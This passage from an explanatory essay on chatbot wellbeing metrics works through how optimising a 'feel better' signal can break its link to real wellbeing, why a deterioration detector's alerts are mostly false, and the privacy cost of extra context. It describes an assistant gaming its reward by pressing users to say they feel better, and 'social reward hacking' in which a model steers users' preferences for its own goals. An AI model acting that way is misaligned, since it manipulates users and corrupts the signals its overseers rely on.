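A correlation in the logs can establish only the first of these. To check the second, the company needs several randomised trials that measure both the signal and later wellbeing. Each trial would need thousands of people to detect the small effects typical of chatbots. Mood straight after a conversation already looks doubtful as a surrogate, because in the trial of warmer and colder models, warmth improved it slightly but made no measurable difference to emotional health after a month.

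Optimisation can break a link that was real. Suppose 20% of users say they feel better at the end of a conversation, and a month later they rate their lives 7.5 on average, compared with 7.0 for everyone else. The overall mean is:

(0.2 × 7.5) + (0.8 × 7.0) = 7.1

The company trains the assistant to get more users to say this, and the share rises to 60%. If the link still held, the mean would rise to:

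(0.6 × 7.5) + (0.4 × 7.0) = 7.3

But the assistant may simply have learned to ask "Do you feel better now?" until people politely agree. Nobody's life has changed, so the mean is still 7.1. The people who say they feel better are now a mixture of the original 20% and another 40% who are no better off, and their average is:

((0.2 × 7.5) + (0.4 × 7.0)) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 7.17

The gap between users who say it and users who don't has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.17. A company that looked only at the signal would think it had tripled its success. To catch the mistake, it would have to keep surveying a random sample of users and exclude their answers from training.

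Phang and colleagues discuss a more worrying version, social reward hacking, in which a model uses emotional cues to shape people's behaviour or preferences for its own goals. They admit that this is hard to distinguish from acceptable influence. An assistant that urges a discouraged language learner to keep going also influences what the learner wants, but the learner chose the goal.

### What an alert is worth

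Suppose the makers of Ruth's chatbot build a detector for users whose wellbeing is deteriorating. It flags 80% of these users (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). In a given month, 2% of 10,000 users are deteriorating.

| | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

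Only a small share of the alerts are right:

160 ÷ 1,140 ≈ 14%

The detector is fairly accurate, but users who are not deteriorating outnumber those who are by 49 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among them produces most of the alerts. If the company ran the detector every month and its errors were independent, about 72% of users who never deteriorated would get at least one false alert within a year (1 − 0.9¹²).

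No study described here comes close to this accuracy. Sehgal and colleagues' model identified 49% of people with moderate or worse symptoms and correctly ruled out such symptoms in about 68% of the others. At those rates, if 2% of users were deteriorating, about 3% of alerts would be correct.

Raising specificity helps most. At 99%, the 980 false alerts would fall to 98, and 62% of all alerts would be right. The company could also follow each alert with a short set of questions. If these had the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors were unrelated to the detector's, 128 of the 160 deteriorating users and 98 of the 980 others would remain:

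128 ÷ (128 + 98) ≈ 57%

But the two steps together would miss 72 of the 200 people who were deteriorating, compared with 40 for the detector alone.

How accurate an alert needs to be depends on the response it triggers. If the chatbot just asks Ruth how her week has been, a false alert does little harm. Restricting her access or contacting her family would be much harder to defend when the alert has a 14% chance of being right.

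### The privacy cost of more context

Collecting more context could improve the detector, but perhaps not by much. Ruth's calendar might show that she is on holiday, her location that she hasn't left home, and her private messages that a friend is seriously ill. In the Instagram study, however, the models read tens of thousands of adolescents' messages and still misjudged how supported the adolescents felt.

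Private messages also involve other people. A company that read Ruth's messages to understand her would learn about her friends' illnesses and divorces too, and those friends may never have used its product or agreed to its terms.

Phang and colleagues reduced the intrusion by letting only automated classifiers read the conversations and keeping only the resulting labels. This is much better than having employees read them, but the labels stayed linked to users' account numbers so the researchers could follow people over time. A record that someone is "potentially dependent" is sensitive in itself. It could leak, or an insurer or a court might ask for it, and in the example above most people with an alert on file would not have been deteriorating.

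The company can find out whether a feature harms people on average by surveying volunteers in a randomised trial, so it does not need such records for that purpose. For individual users, Sehgal and colleagues suggest lighter measures, such as optional summaries of recurring themes, or pointing someone to help only when they disclose much more than they usually do. Detecting that change still requires the system to keep some history, so users should be able to see it, delete it and switch the feature off.

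Ruth's chatbot could also offer a weekly check-in that stores her answers only on her phone. A single answer about life satisfaction would have to change by about four points before measurement error became an unlikely explanation. But Ruth could say why she has been talking to the chatbot so much this week.
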